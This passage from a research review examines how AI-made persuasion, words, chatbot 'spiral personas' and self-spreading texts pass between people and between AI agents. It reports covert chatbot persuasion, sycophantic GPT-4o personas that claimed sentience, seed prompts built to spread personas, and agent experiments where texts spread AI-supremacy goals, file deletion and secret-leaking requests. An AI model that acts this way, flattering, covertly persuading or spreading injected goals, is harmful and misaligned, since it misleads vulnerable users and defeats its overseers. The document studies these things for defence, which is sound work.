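These figures also apply only to people who discuss a policy at length. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday use. After a month, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had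 one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The 1-point result could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more sensitive index based on three questions showed an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, much smaller than the open conversation's effect of 0.36.

Part of the reason is that the covert arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open discussion. But participants whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded, so rarity isn't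 the whole explanation.

Comparing 1 point with 21 probably exaggerates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, which is also when participants in the other experiment had changed their minds most. A covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for one in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, three times the overall figure but less than a third of the effect of an open conversation. This group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive.

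Both experiments measure how much exposure changes the person exposed. Even a small effect could matter if enough people use the same chatbot. If one chatbot raised support for a position by 1 percentage point among 100 million users, a million more of them would support it, even if none of them persuaded anyone else.

### What does a persuaded person pass on?

To find out whether an AI-made opinion is contagious, researchers would have to follow the friends and families of the people AI persuades. Neither experiment did this, and no published study seems to have done it either.

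The closest evidence comes from experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, in which people said they would be more willing to share arguments for the opposing side when they thought AI had written them. This suggests that AI might help an argument get past the third step, but people often don't do what they say they would.

The results for human persuaders give some reason to expect chains of persuasion to be short. Random members of the public moved their partners by 4.7 points, about a third as much as AI did. If people persuaded by AI are no more persuasive than that, each would need about three such conversations to change others as much in total as the AI changed them. They would also have to remember enough of the AI's case to repeat it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and most people would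 probably forget most of them.

Friends might be more persuasive than these strangers, because people trust them and can return to a subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. A person could also pass on the original argument without weakening it, by sending a friend the AI's own text or suggesting that the friend talk to the same chatbot. Covert persuasion may discourage such recommendations, though. In the eight-week experiment, participants with the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend than those with an ordinary one.

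### How far do AI-made posts travel?

Sharing on social media is easier to observe than conversation, but the size of a post's audience doesn't show how the post spread. A post can reach a million people directly from a celebrity's account, or through a long series of shares that each add only a few more.

Sharad Goel and colleagues (2016) proposed a measure called structural virality to tell these cases apart. It is the average number of steps between every pair of posts in a sharing tree:

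structural virality = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Structural virality is the average number of steps between any two posts that spread from the same original. If 100 people repost the original directly, the average is about 1.98, because any two reposts are two steps apart and each is one step from the original. If each person instead reposts from the one before, the same 101 posts form a single chain and the average is 34. Goel and colleagues studied a billion sharing events on Twitter and found that structural virality was usually low, even for popular content, and that large audiences mostly came from one big broadcast.

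In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) measured the structural virality of images on Reddit. Images that their software classified as both AI-made and misleading averaged 7.14, against 0.56 for misleading images that were not AI-made. But Reddit often doesn't record where a user found an image, and in those cases the researchers linked each post to the one immediately before it in time. If 27 people had independently taken an image from the same website, this method would have linked their posts into a chain of 27.

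The averages suggest that almost every sharing tree was a single chain. In the AI-made and misleading group, the average tree had 26.96 posts and a depth of 25.96 steps. Only a single chain has a depth exactly one less than its number of posts, and the other groups show the same gap. The structural virality figures therefore show that these images appeared in more posts, not that they passed through more people.

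Better data exist on how often people repost AI-made content. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) compared 6,024 misleading AI-made posts on X with about 76,000 other misleading posts. The AI-made posts received 16% more reposts and 19% more likes, after allowing for topic, tone, format and the account's following.

That 16% doesn't measure how contagious the posts were. If the original audience of an ordinary post reposts it 100 times, and each repost leads to 0.5 more on average, the post gets 200 reposts in total. An AI-made post could get 232, or 16% more, if its original audience reposted it 116 times and nothing else changed, or if the audience still reposted it 100 times but each repost led to about 0.57 more. The post is more contagious only in the second case, and its reproduction number is still well below 1.

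A larger dataset suggests that AI-made images and videos become popular in a less contagious way. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) studied more than 150,000 posts on X that users had flagged for misleading images or videos. AI-made images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as among image posts in general, and AI-made videos were 1.25 times as common among popular videos. But AI-made images and videos owed more of their popularity to likes, and less to reposts and replies, than real pictures with false captions did. A like doesn't send a post to the user's followers, although it may lead the platform itself to recommend the post more widely.

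Both studies of X cover only posts that users had flagged as misleading. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, studied almost a million ordinary LinkedIn posts. They used software to score how much AI had contributed to each post, from 0 to 1. For a given author, each increase of 0.1 went with 1.5% more reactions and comments. Most of this was because AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, and such posts do better whether or not they use AI.

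A few of the LinkedIn posts also slightly resemble chain letters, because they ask readers to share them. Authors who used the most AI made this request in 5.6% of their posts, compared with 2.2% for those who used the least. Wu and colleagues counted reactions and comments but not shares, so they don't show whether the requests worked.

### A strategy that people taught each other

One experiment follows a strategy from an AI to a person and then to other people. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had people play a game in which they made ten moves through a network and won or lost points on each. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach moves worth 400 points each. People rarely discover this because they tend to avoid early losses. A small game-playing program, not an LLM,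 found the strategy in less than five minutes by playing on a thousand networks.

The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups had three AI players in the first generation and none afterwards. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and then recorded their own moves for the next generation. They knew some players might be machines, but not which ones.

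Of the 600 people in the groups without AI, only one discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 groups that had started with AI players, people in every later generation used it. The last generation learned it three generations after people had last watched an AI play. In the other six groups, the strategy died out.

This is contagion in the strict sense, because the later players had no contact with the source and, judging by the groups without AI, were very unlikely to have found the strategy by themselves. But the conditions favoured its spread, since everyone had to learn from someone and could see who had scored well. Every generation also had eight players, so the experiment can't show how fast the strategy would spread if people were free to ignore it.

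It also matters that the strategy worked. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that people will keep a machine's discovery only if it is hard to find unaided, easy enough to learn and visibly better than the alternatives. "Delve" has no comparable advantage over "explore". A persuasive argument may have one, but people can't easily see whether holding an opinion has helped someone else. The AI-made ideas most likely to spread from person to person may therefore be useful techniques. That would fit the "cognitive virus" proposal's emphasis on usefulness better than its warnings about lost ability.

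The changes in vocabulary, style and opinion seem to come mostly from a common source, though an unknown amount also spreads between people. Reposting passes content from person to person by its nature, but the figures for AI-made posts don't distinguish long chains of reposts from large initial audiences.

AI-made words and opinions can also pass between people indirectly. Sourati and colleagues point out that AI-influenced writing becomes training data for later models, which then influence more people. Similarly, sick people can infect others they never meet by contaminating a shared well, and each case makes the water a little worse. AI companies can interrupt this loop, at least for words. "Delve" became more common in human writing and speech after ChatGPT's release, yet GPT-5 uses it less than people do.

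## Have chatbot personas spread from user to user?

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting text that could give other people's chatbots a particular persona, which is the character a chatbot's answers express, such as a patient tutor. The persona in these cases was a mystic that claimed to be sentient. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, named these characters "spiral personas" because their writing keeps returning to spirals, along with recursion, awakening and AI consciousness. Some of their text is designed to create more spiral personas, so it resembles a chain letter much more than an ordinary chatbot answer does.

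### What Lopez found

Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case an AI assistant distorted the results. Almost nothing matched the pattern before January 2025. A few cases appeared over the next three months, followed by a burst at the start of April. The vast majority of cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had released in May 2024.

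Many people blamed the boom on an update in late April 2025 that made GPT-4o notoriously sycophantic. Lopez points out that the boom had already started by then, and suspects an update of 27 March instead. ChatGPT became able to remember past chats on 10 April, which users said contributed to their experiences, but this also came slightly too late to explain the boom.

In a typical case, a user reported in April that their chatbot had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on Reddit, often with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. The user gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote most of the comments. Some users then took on a project, such as a website, a discussion group or a campaign for AI rights. By July some accounts contained almost nothing written by a human, but from August many users drifted back to their old interests.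 Lopez thinks that most cases were harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but that few involved psychosis.

Lopez uses "seed" for a short prompt designed to bring out a spiral persona in whatever chatbot receives it, and "spore" for a longer record of a particular persona. A spore lets a user restore that persona in a new chat or move it to another company's model.

Lopez could only find people who posted in public, and treated certain alchemical symbols as a good sign of a spiral persona. A search like this can't show how common the personas were, and it probably makes them look more alike than they were.

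### Where the chain has gaps

For a persona to spread, a model has to produce it, the user has to post text written by it, and that text has to make the persona appear in someone else's chat. The evidence is weaker for each later step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model produces a spiral persona | Observed: Lopez got GPT-4o to do it with little prompting |
| The user posts text from it | Observed in many public accounts |
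| Someone else gives a posted seed to a model | Observed in a few transcripts |
| The seed brings out a similar persona | Observed in a few of Lopez's own trials |
| The new user posts text that recruits a third person | Inferred |
| Posts enter training data and shape later models | Inferred |

Lopez tried a few seeds with GPT-5, and they produced the right kind of persona about half the time. But the trials didn't include other prompts for comparison. If an ordinary mystical prompt had worked 40% of the time, the seeds' special wording would account for only about 10 percentage points.

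Spores, or text used to restore a persona, are less infectious than the name suggests, because a user who moves a persona from ChatGPT to Claude has put it in a second model without affecting another person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had a chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another, revising it along the way. This is good evidence that text can restore a persona, but all the copies were in one person's chats.

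In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), an update to the original post, Lopez writes that the behaviour usually seemed to arise spontaneously, without a seed. This puts a rough limit on how contagious the personas were. Suppose that 7,000 out of 10,000 cases arose spontaneously and the other 3,000 each came from an earlier case. Each case then caused 0.3 others on average. If "usually" means more than half the time, the average must be below 0.5. In an epidemic that starts with one patient, the average over the whole outbreak is close to 1, because everyone except the first patient caught the disease from someone else.

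Lopez's impression could be wrong, since people don't always mention where they got a prompt. In the few full transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed, although people who share transcripts may be more likely to share seeds. Other figures still suggest weak transmission. CivAI reports that about 30% of cases led to a project. If only those users recruited anyone, each would have needed to bring in more than three others on average to keep the number of cases from falling. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts drew little or no response, and that some of their owners seemed to be writing more for future training data than for people.

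Some users did form communities, though. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* relays Rolling Stone's reporting that users found each other and promoted the ideas together on Reddit and Discord. News of the personas could also draw people in without any seed. One person who replied to Lopez's post had heard about the personas, became interested in studying them, and then spent April to late June 2025 in what the person described as an altered state with grandiose delusions.

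Personas could plausibly spread through training data, but slowly. The best-known precedent is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which became famous enough for later models to learn about it from the internet. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) offers a way to study this, using 4,536 stories that twelve models wrote with Bing's original instructions, with only the sentence "You are Sydney", or with no instructions. If a model writes like Sydney when given only the name, it must have learned the character in training. Researchers could study spiral personas the same way by comparing models trained before and after April 2025.

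### What happened when GPT-4o went away

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users a few days later. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after the withdrawal, according to CivAI. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Spiral posts dropped sharply afterwards, according to a Verge report summarised in TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026).

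The seeds were still online, and Lopez had found that most of the major models could take on a spiral persona. If the personas could have kept spreading through those models, many new cases should have kept appearing. According to one reply to a later post on the subject, new cases more or less stopped.

This looks much like closing a contaminated well, but a contagious outbreak could have ended the same way. If GPT-4o was unusually easy to seed with a persona, withdrawing it would have left personas far fewer chats to spread to, and cases would have dwindled even if every one had come from another user. The timing of the start is better evidence for a common source. If Lopez is right about the March update, it reached a vast number of users at once, just before the burst of cases.

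Existing cases continued after new ones stopped appearing. TechRepublic reports that about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject in August 2026. Shortly before GPT-4o was withdrawn, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were also trying to build their own versions of the model.

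The 2025 campaign to restore GPT-4o may be the most virus-like episode. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the messages asking for its return were clearly written by GPT-4o itself. Lopez suspects this was more than luck. OpenAI gives a more ordinary explanation, that paying users wanted more time to change how they worked and preferred the model's warmth. People who use a chatbot to write all their messages would also use it to write their complaints, so the style of those complaints doesn't show that GPT-4o was protecting itself.

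### The same themes without any contact

The models behind these personas had learned from much the same text, which could lead them to similar ideas independently. Odd vocabulary shared by personas on unconnected accounts therefore does not prove that one copied another. Lopez found users who were upset that others had posted "their" insights, and took this as a sign that the main themes had arisen separately in most cases.

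John David Pressman, who replied to Lopez's post, had been recording similar themes since well before 2025. Earlier models repeatedly mentioned recursion, dreams, webs and the void when they wrote about their own awareness. Pressman posted an example from Meta's Llama 2 in September 2023. Anthropic also found that conversations between copies of its Claude Opus 4 model tended to drift towards spirituality and consciousness, with no user to encourage it.

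Lopez has since produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. TechRepublic notes that Gemma's training data ended in August 2024, months before the first wave of cases. The model therefore can't have learned the behaviour from spiral posts. But Lopez induced it deliberately, so the result shows that the model is capable of the behaviour but not whether it would arise with an ordinary user.

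The strongest argument that shared training data doesn't fully explain the personas concerns "the Ache", a term many of them used for their lack of continuity between chats. Lopez knew of no science-fiction source for it, and Pressman had never seen the phrase in earlier models. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a blog post, replies that the examples all come from a period when users were already copying persona text from each other and the models shared most of their training data. It proposes asking older models neutral questions about the gap between chats. A more expensive test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes spiral posts.

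Another reply to Lopez compares the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other protein could already fold that way, and a seed may likewise trigger something the model was already inclined to do. Adding an unusual but harmless word to a seed could test this. If the word disappeared after a few users passed the seed on but the spirals remained, the spirals probably came from the models.

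### Why people posted for their chatbots

Shared training data explains why the personas were alike, but not why people spent months publishing the personas' manifestos. In a reply to Lopez, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that these users believed they were helping sentient beings in trouble. Anyone who sincerely believed that might well post strange text on Reddit out of altruism, though they would be mistaken about the facts.

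Nostalgebraist compares Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes people building churches and reading the Bible aloud, but never mentions that they think it is true. Another commenter saw this as a strength, because the approach follows how the text spreads without getting lost in doctrine. Nostalgebraist replies that the spread depends on people's choices, so nobody could predict which text will spread next without knowing why people shared this one and not the hundreds of other things they read.

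Lopez agrees that many users acted from altruism or curiosity, but thinks the personas also gave them an inflated sense of their own importance. Lopez argues that good intentions don't settle whether the relationship is parasitic, just as a fungus that controls an ant would still be a parasite if the ant felt happy about it. That is fair, but calling something a parasite implies harm to the host, and Lopez says little in the post about what individual users believed or how the relationship affected them, partly to protect their privacy. Altruism is therefore a good explanation of the posting, and is compatible with the text spreading from person to person.

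### What parasitology predicts

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asks what would follow if the parasite comparison were right. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied, which can exist in models, posts and people's minds, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A persona could therefore express only kindness while the text behind it spread in ways that harmed people. Selection might favour personas that seem to suffer, because users would want to rescue them.

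Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it gets from host to host. If it needs a host who is up and about, it does badly when it makes the host too ill. Douglas applies this to the ways a persona might spread:

| Route | What the user has to do | Predicted harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with the chatbot | Keep coming back | Low |
| Public posts and discussion groups | Stay well enough to post | Higher |
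| Training data for future models | Upload the text once | Highest |

When AIs pass the text directly to each other, nothing selects against harm to people, because the text no longer needs them.

The worst documented cases don't fit this pattern well. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who had come to harm, many of whom had long, intimate conversations with a chatbot. Douglas would expect such conversations to have relatively mild effects. But Moore and colleagues chose these people because they had been harmed, so the study can't show whether private relationships are more or less harmful on average.

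Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a different route or audience. It would count against the theory if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, or if single personas used several routes at once. As of August 2026, TechRepublic was still describing one phenomenon with the same themes, and no one seems to have documented separate strains. Lopez's original cases also mixed the routes, with the same users posting seeds, saving spores and writing for future training data. The theory is doing badly by Douglas's own test, although Douglas warned that strains would take longer to appear if cases stayed few.

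Douglas also predicted that useful behaviour, such as asking for memory or spreading seeds, would outlast decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols. The spirals were still there in 2026, but Douglas had said that they might be useful too, so their survival is weak evidence for or against the prediction. Douglas also expected subtler personas to appear within months if AI companies began suppressing the obvious ones. Posts fell sharply after GPT-4o was withdrawn, though a persona that had become good at avoiding attention would be hard to find.

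Douglas treats the text as the thing being copied, and users do alter it as they pass it on. One critic missed this point in replying that Darwinian selection doesn't apply at all because companies shape models through training and copy them without errors. The more serious problem, which the witch-hunt theory shares, is that nobody has shown that some versions of a seed spread further than others because of how they differ.

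### Vulnerable people and flattering software

A chatbot persona can influence someone without other users being involved. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 participants, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or other markers of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Messages that expressed love or friendship tended to be followed by much longer conversations, and often occurred close to claims of sentience.

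These are some of the most direct data on what happens inside such conversations, but they include no figures for ordinary users, so it's impossible to know how unusual 80% is. An AI model did most of the labelling, although it agreed with the researchers almost as often as they agreed with each other. Moore and colleagues note that claims of sentience could either prolong a conversation or result from a long one.

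*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulations to show that a flattering chatbot can drive even a perfectly logical user towards a false belief, with no other person involved. As a simpler example, suppose someone gives an idea a 1% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. If the chatbot agrees ten separate times, the person should now be 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with anything, its agreement is not evidence, and the chance is still 1%.

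Flattery explains GPT-4o's role fairly well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. But flattery doesn't explain why the personas wrote about spirals in particular, or why strangers posted seeds for each other. The most likely account is that the models already had the themes, GPT-4o's warmth drew people in, their beliefs about sentience led them to post, and some of those posts brought in a smaller number of others.

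### What the prevalence figures count

Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 spiral cases across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X at one point in 2025, but considers the number uncertain. It leaves out people who kept their personas private and might count someone with several accounts more than once. If ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, 10,000 cases would be one for every 80,000 users.

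In October 2025, OpenAI gave much larger figures. It estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) converts the 0.07% to 560,000 people.

OpenAI warns that finding such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 0.02% of users had these symptoms, and a detector caught 90% of them but also flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and only about a quarter of those would be real cases. Psychosis and mania also existed long before chatbots, so some users would have them even without ChatGPT.

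Hospital records give much smaller numbers. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It found 28 people, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode.

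Bergson and colleagues' figure isn't really comparable with OpenAI's, though they think the two converge. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and depends on a doctor recording that the patient used a chatbot, while OpenAI's is a share of all ChatGPT users in a single week. The Vanderbilt team also notes that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release. That period made up more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so most cases would probably have fallen in it anyway.

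In Denmark, a similar search of psychiatric records found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including 11 whose delusions had got worse, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Individual case reports are hard to interpret for other reasons. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a woman whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged. They cleared up with treatment and later came back, but by then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted stimulants as well as continuing to use chatbots heavily. A June 2026 review, *Characterizing the spiral*, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused someone's delusions. (The "spiral" in its title is a proposed cycle of reinforcement between user and chatbot, not the personas' symbol.)

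Even perfect figures would measure distress, not spread. A person can become psychotic while talking to a chatbot that never mentions spirals, and many users with spiral personas were never psychotic. The counts don't record whether a patient got the idea from another user or passed it on, so no one can calculate a reproduction number from them. Shah and Morrin contrast their own patient, a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania, with *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on the delusion of someone close to them. In *folie à deux*, psychiatrists can identify the person the delusion came from. Shah and Morrin's patient had a chatbot that agreed with him and contradicted his doctors. Shah and Morrin consider the chatbot a contributing factor in his illness but not the main cause.

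## Do ideas spread from one AI agent to another?

Studies of podcasts and Reddit posts can rarely show who got a word or a persona from whom. AI agents leave better evidence because they communicate in text that researchers can record in full, and many agents keep notes in files that researchers can read before and after a conversation. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that an experimenter can also put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which is impossible with a person.

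### A team and a chain

In *Mind Viruses*, Vassilis Papadopoulos, McNair Shah and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They deliberately created texts containing such ideas or goals and tested them in two settings.

In one setup, five agents worked on a shared coding project while a sixth, which could only send messages, had instructions to spread an ideology. The ideologies were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AIs, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end of each run, the researchers told the five coding agents that their context was about to be wiped and gave them a last chance to write down what mattered to them. Another LLM then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, which meant that its notes clearly advocated the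 ideology.

This test is fairly strict because an agent might chat about whales out of politeness but has less reason to leave itself notes about them. It can also miss cases. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't write to its memory in the AI welfare runs, so it would have counted as uninfected no matter what it told the other agents.

The harmless ideologies spread in nearly every model. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate sperm whale clicks. AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy abandoned their coding and often discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that hadn't, though they rarely did anything seriously harmful.

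The sixth agent could message everyone, so a whole team could adopt an idea without any teammate passing it on, much as a village can fall ill from one contaminated well. When the researchers let the sixth agent contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest, far fewer agents adopted the idea.

The other setting, a chain of brief meetings, tests transmission more directly. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each and then lose everything except what they have saved in files. Each newly infected agent goes on to meet agents that have never seen the text. If an infected agent passes the text on in a share p of its meetings and meets n uninfected agents, its reproduction number is:

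R = p × n

A text that succeeds in half of all meetings therefore spreads only if each infected agent meets more than two others. For texts that asked agents to carry out a particular action, the success rate fell slightly at the second meeting in the chain and then stayed about the same. The chain measures the success rate, p, but not the number of others an agent would meet in practice, n, because the researchers chose the meetings. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) describes a simulation in which each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out.

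Some ideologies lasted for ten meetings but changed along the way. One text began as a claim that agents owed their existence to American technology, and several meetings later it had become a remark about depending on Linux. Another began as a call for AI rights. It later dropped the mention of rights but still included the call to treat the next agent as real. These texts spread just as well after losing their original message.

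Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents who retold a text in their own words tended to move it towards something they found more acceptable. Sperber said something similar about folk tales. The content was much more stable when agents copied the text word for word. Both kinds of transmission that Dawkins and Sperber argued about therefore occur among agents, and the researchers could tell them apart by comparing files.

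### What made agents resistant

Susceptibility depended heavily on the model, and a model that resisted one kind of text could accept another.

| Model | AI supremacy, in the team | Texts asking for an action, in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Haiku |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not reported | Mostly resisted |
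| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

Sonnet resisted so strongly that even the first agent, which started with the text in its instructions, deleted it and warned its partner. More capable models were often more resistant, but GPT-5.4 was a clear exception.

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. No harmful ideology spread among Haiku agents in the chain, and a written request to leak secrets also failed with them. However, Haiku agents did pass on a text that led them to delete a user's files.

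Where an agent stored the text also affected how often it spread. Each agent in the chain had a persona file, which it could edit and which became part of its instructions whenever it started up. Agents with the text in this file infected their partner in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file. The lower rate was mostly because those agents never brought the text up.

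Agents with a job to do were less likely to spread a text than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted them. An infected agent would find its unfinished project, get on with it and never mention the text. A task would presumably protect an agent less if it involved passing the text on. Giving agents a colourful personality didn't protect them, and one agent playing a pirate accepted a text in pirate language.

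The most effective protection was a short warning that some ideas promote their own spread, and that agents should refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. This stopped the action texts almost completely. The researchers then tested more than 150 new texts on warned Haiku agents, and none spread past the first agent it reached. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partner to remove the text.

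The warning works so well partly because these texts had to contain an open request to be passed on. Texts that omitted the request or made it less prominent tended to stop spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues can't rule out that a subtler text would spread despite the warning, and they tested the warning only in short meetings between agents with little else to do.

### Consciousness, resonance and echoes

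Many of the texts that spread had a similar style, whatever they were about. They mentioned consciousness, memory, resonance, mirrors and echoes, or addressed agents as "nodes" in a network. Spiral personas use much of the same language, which might suggest that such language helps a text to spread.

The evidence for this is mixed. An LLM wrote the texts, and its first attempts already contained most of this language. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of first attempts and 99% of the texts that spread well, while the language of resonance appeared in 29% and 22%, respectively. Selection for spread therefore didn't produce the style. Most other models the researchers tried also used this style when asked to write a text of this kind.

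Removing the style usually made a text spread less well, especially if the text was harmful, but some texts still spread well. The simplest explanation is that LLMs have learned to associate this language with ideas that spread, and that the association helps a little. This explanation also gives some support to the view that spiral personas resemble one another mainly because their underlying models are similar.

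### How many peers does it take?

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) studied ordinary claims that contain no request to pass them on. They showed an agent a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and measured how likely the agent was to accept it too.

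The measured probability of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve as the number of peers grew, which is the pattern of a complex contagion. The first few peers had little effect, the next few had a large one, and further peers again made little difference. If each peer had the same independent chance of convincing the agent, the first few would make the most difference. With a chance of 20% each, the probability of acceptance would be 20% after one peer, 36% after two and 49% after three.

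The number of peers needed for a 50% chance that an agent would accept a claim depended on how well the claim fitted what the agent already believed. For a plausible forecast, it took about three expert peers, but more than nine unreliable ones. Agents were much harder to persuade of a 22°C forecast when they had been told to expect a heatwave or a cold snap. Agents with a sceptical persona never accepted the claim, while credulous ones needed only one peer.

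Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents in a network, where a few started out as believers. For claims on the borderline between spreading and dying out, an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks ended up believing the claim, compared with 43% in random networks with the same number of links. The differences were smaller but in the same direction with a second model and with a second kind of claim, about commuting times. Centola's health forum also reached more people in clustered networks.

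The researchers also gradually added agents that would never give up the belief, until the whole group agreed, then removed these committed agents. The other agents kept the belief even after all the committed ones were gone, which is called hysteresis. The effect was largest for the least plausible claims, which were hard to establish but almost as hard to remove as the others.

The S-shaped curve may partly show that the agents followed their standard instructions, which told each agent that it tended to accept a claim once enough trusted peers had done so, unless the claim was clearly false. The experiment also never gave the agents the actual weather. People who agreed that Boston would reach an absurd temperature the next day would probably change their minds when that day came. Both models were small, and larger ones might respond to evidence differently.

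Baumann and Starnini asked whether such measurements can predict what a whole population will do. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent that declined got another chance each time one more of these accounts shared the post. If f(m) is the probability that it shares when m accounts have done so, then the probability that it has shared by that point is:

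1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(m)]

For example, if the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 50% for the first three accounts, the agent has a 68.5% chance of sharing by the third. Baumann and Starnini measured f by asking the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those that had shared it. These measurements predicted fairly accurately how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to spread widely.

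The predictions failed when they left out how many accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Content mattered most for agents that followed few accounts. When one of three accounts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. So one post could spread among these agents almost as a simple contagion, while another spread as a complex one.

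### A few well-connected agents

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) looks at a different kind of spread, in which agents try to agree on a word. Each agent in a pair chooses one of two words, and they score points if their choices match. The researchers used the measured behaviour of four LLMs to simulate populations of up to 100,000 agents.

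For three of the four models, agents agreed fastest when every agent could meet every other. In networks where each agent had only four neighbours, agreement took up to twelve times as long, because neighbours often settled on a word that the rest of the population didn't use. The fourth model, Llama 3.1, didn't follow this pattern. For one pair of words, its agents could agree only in some of the sparse networks.

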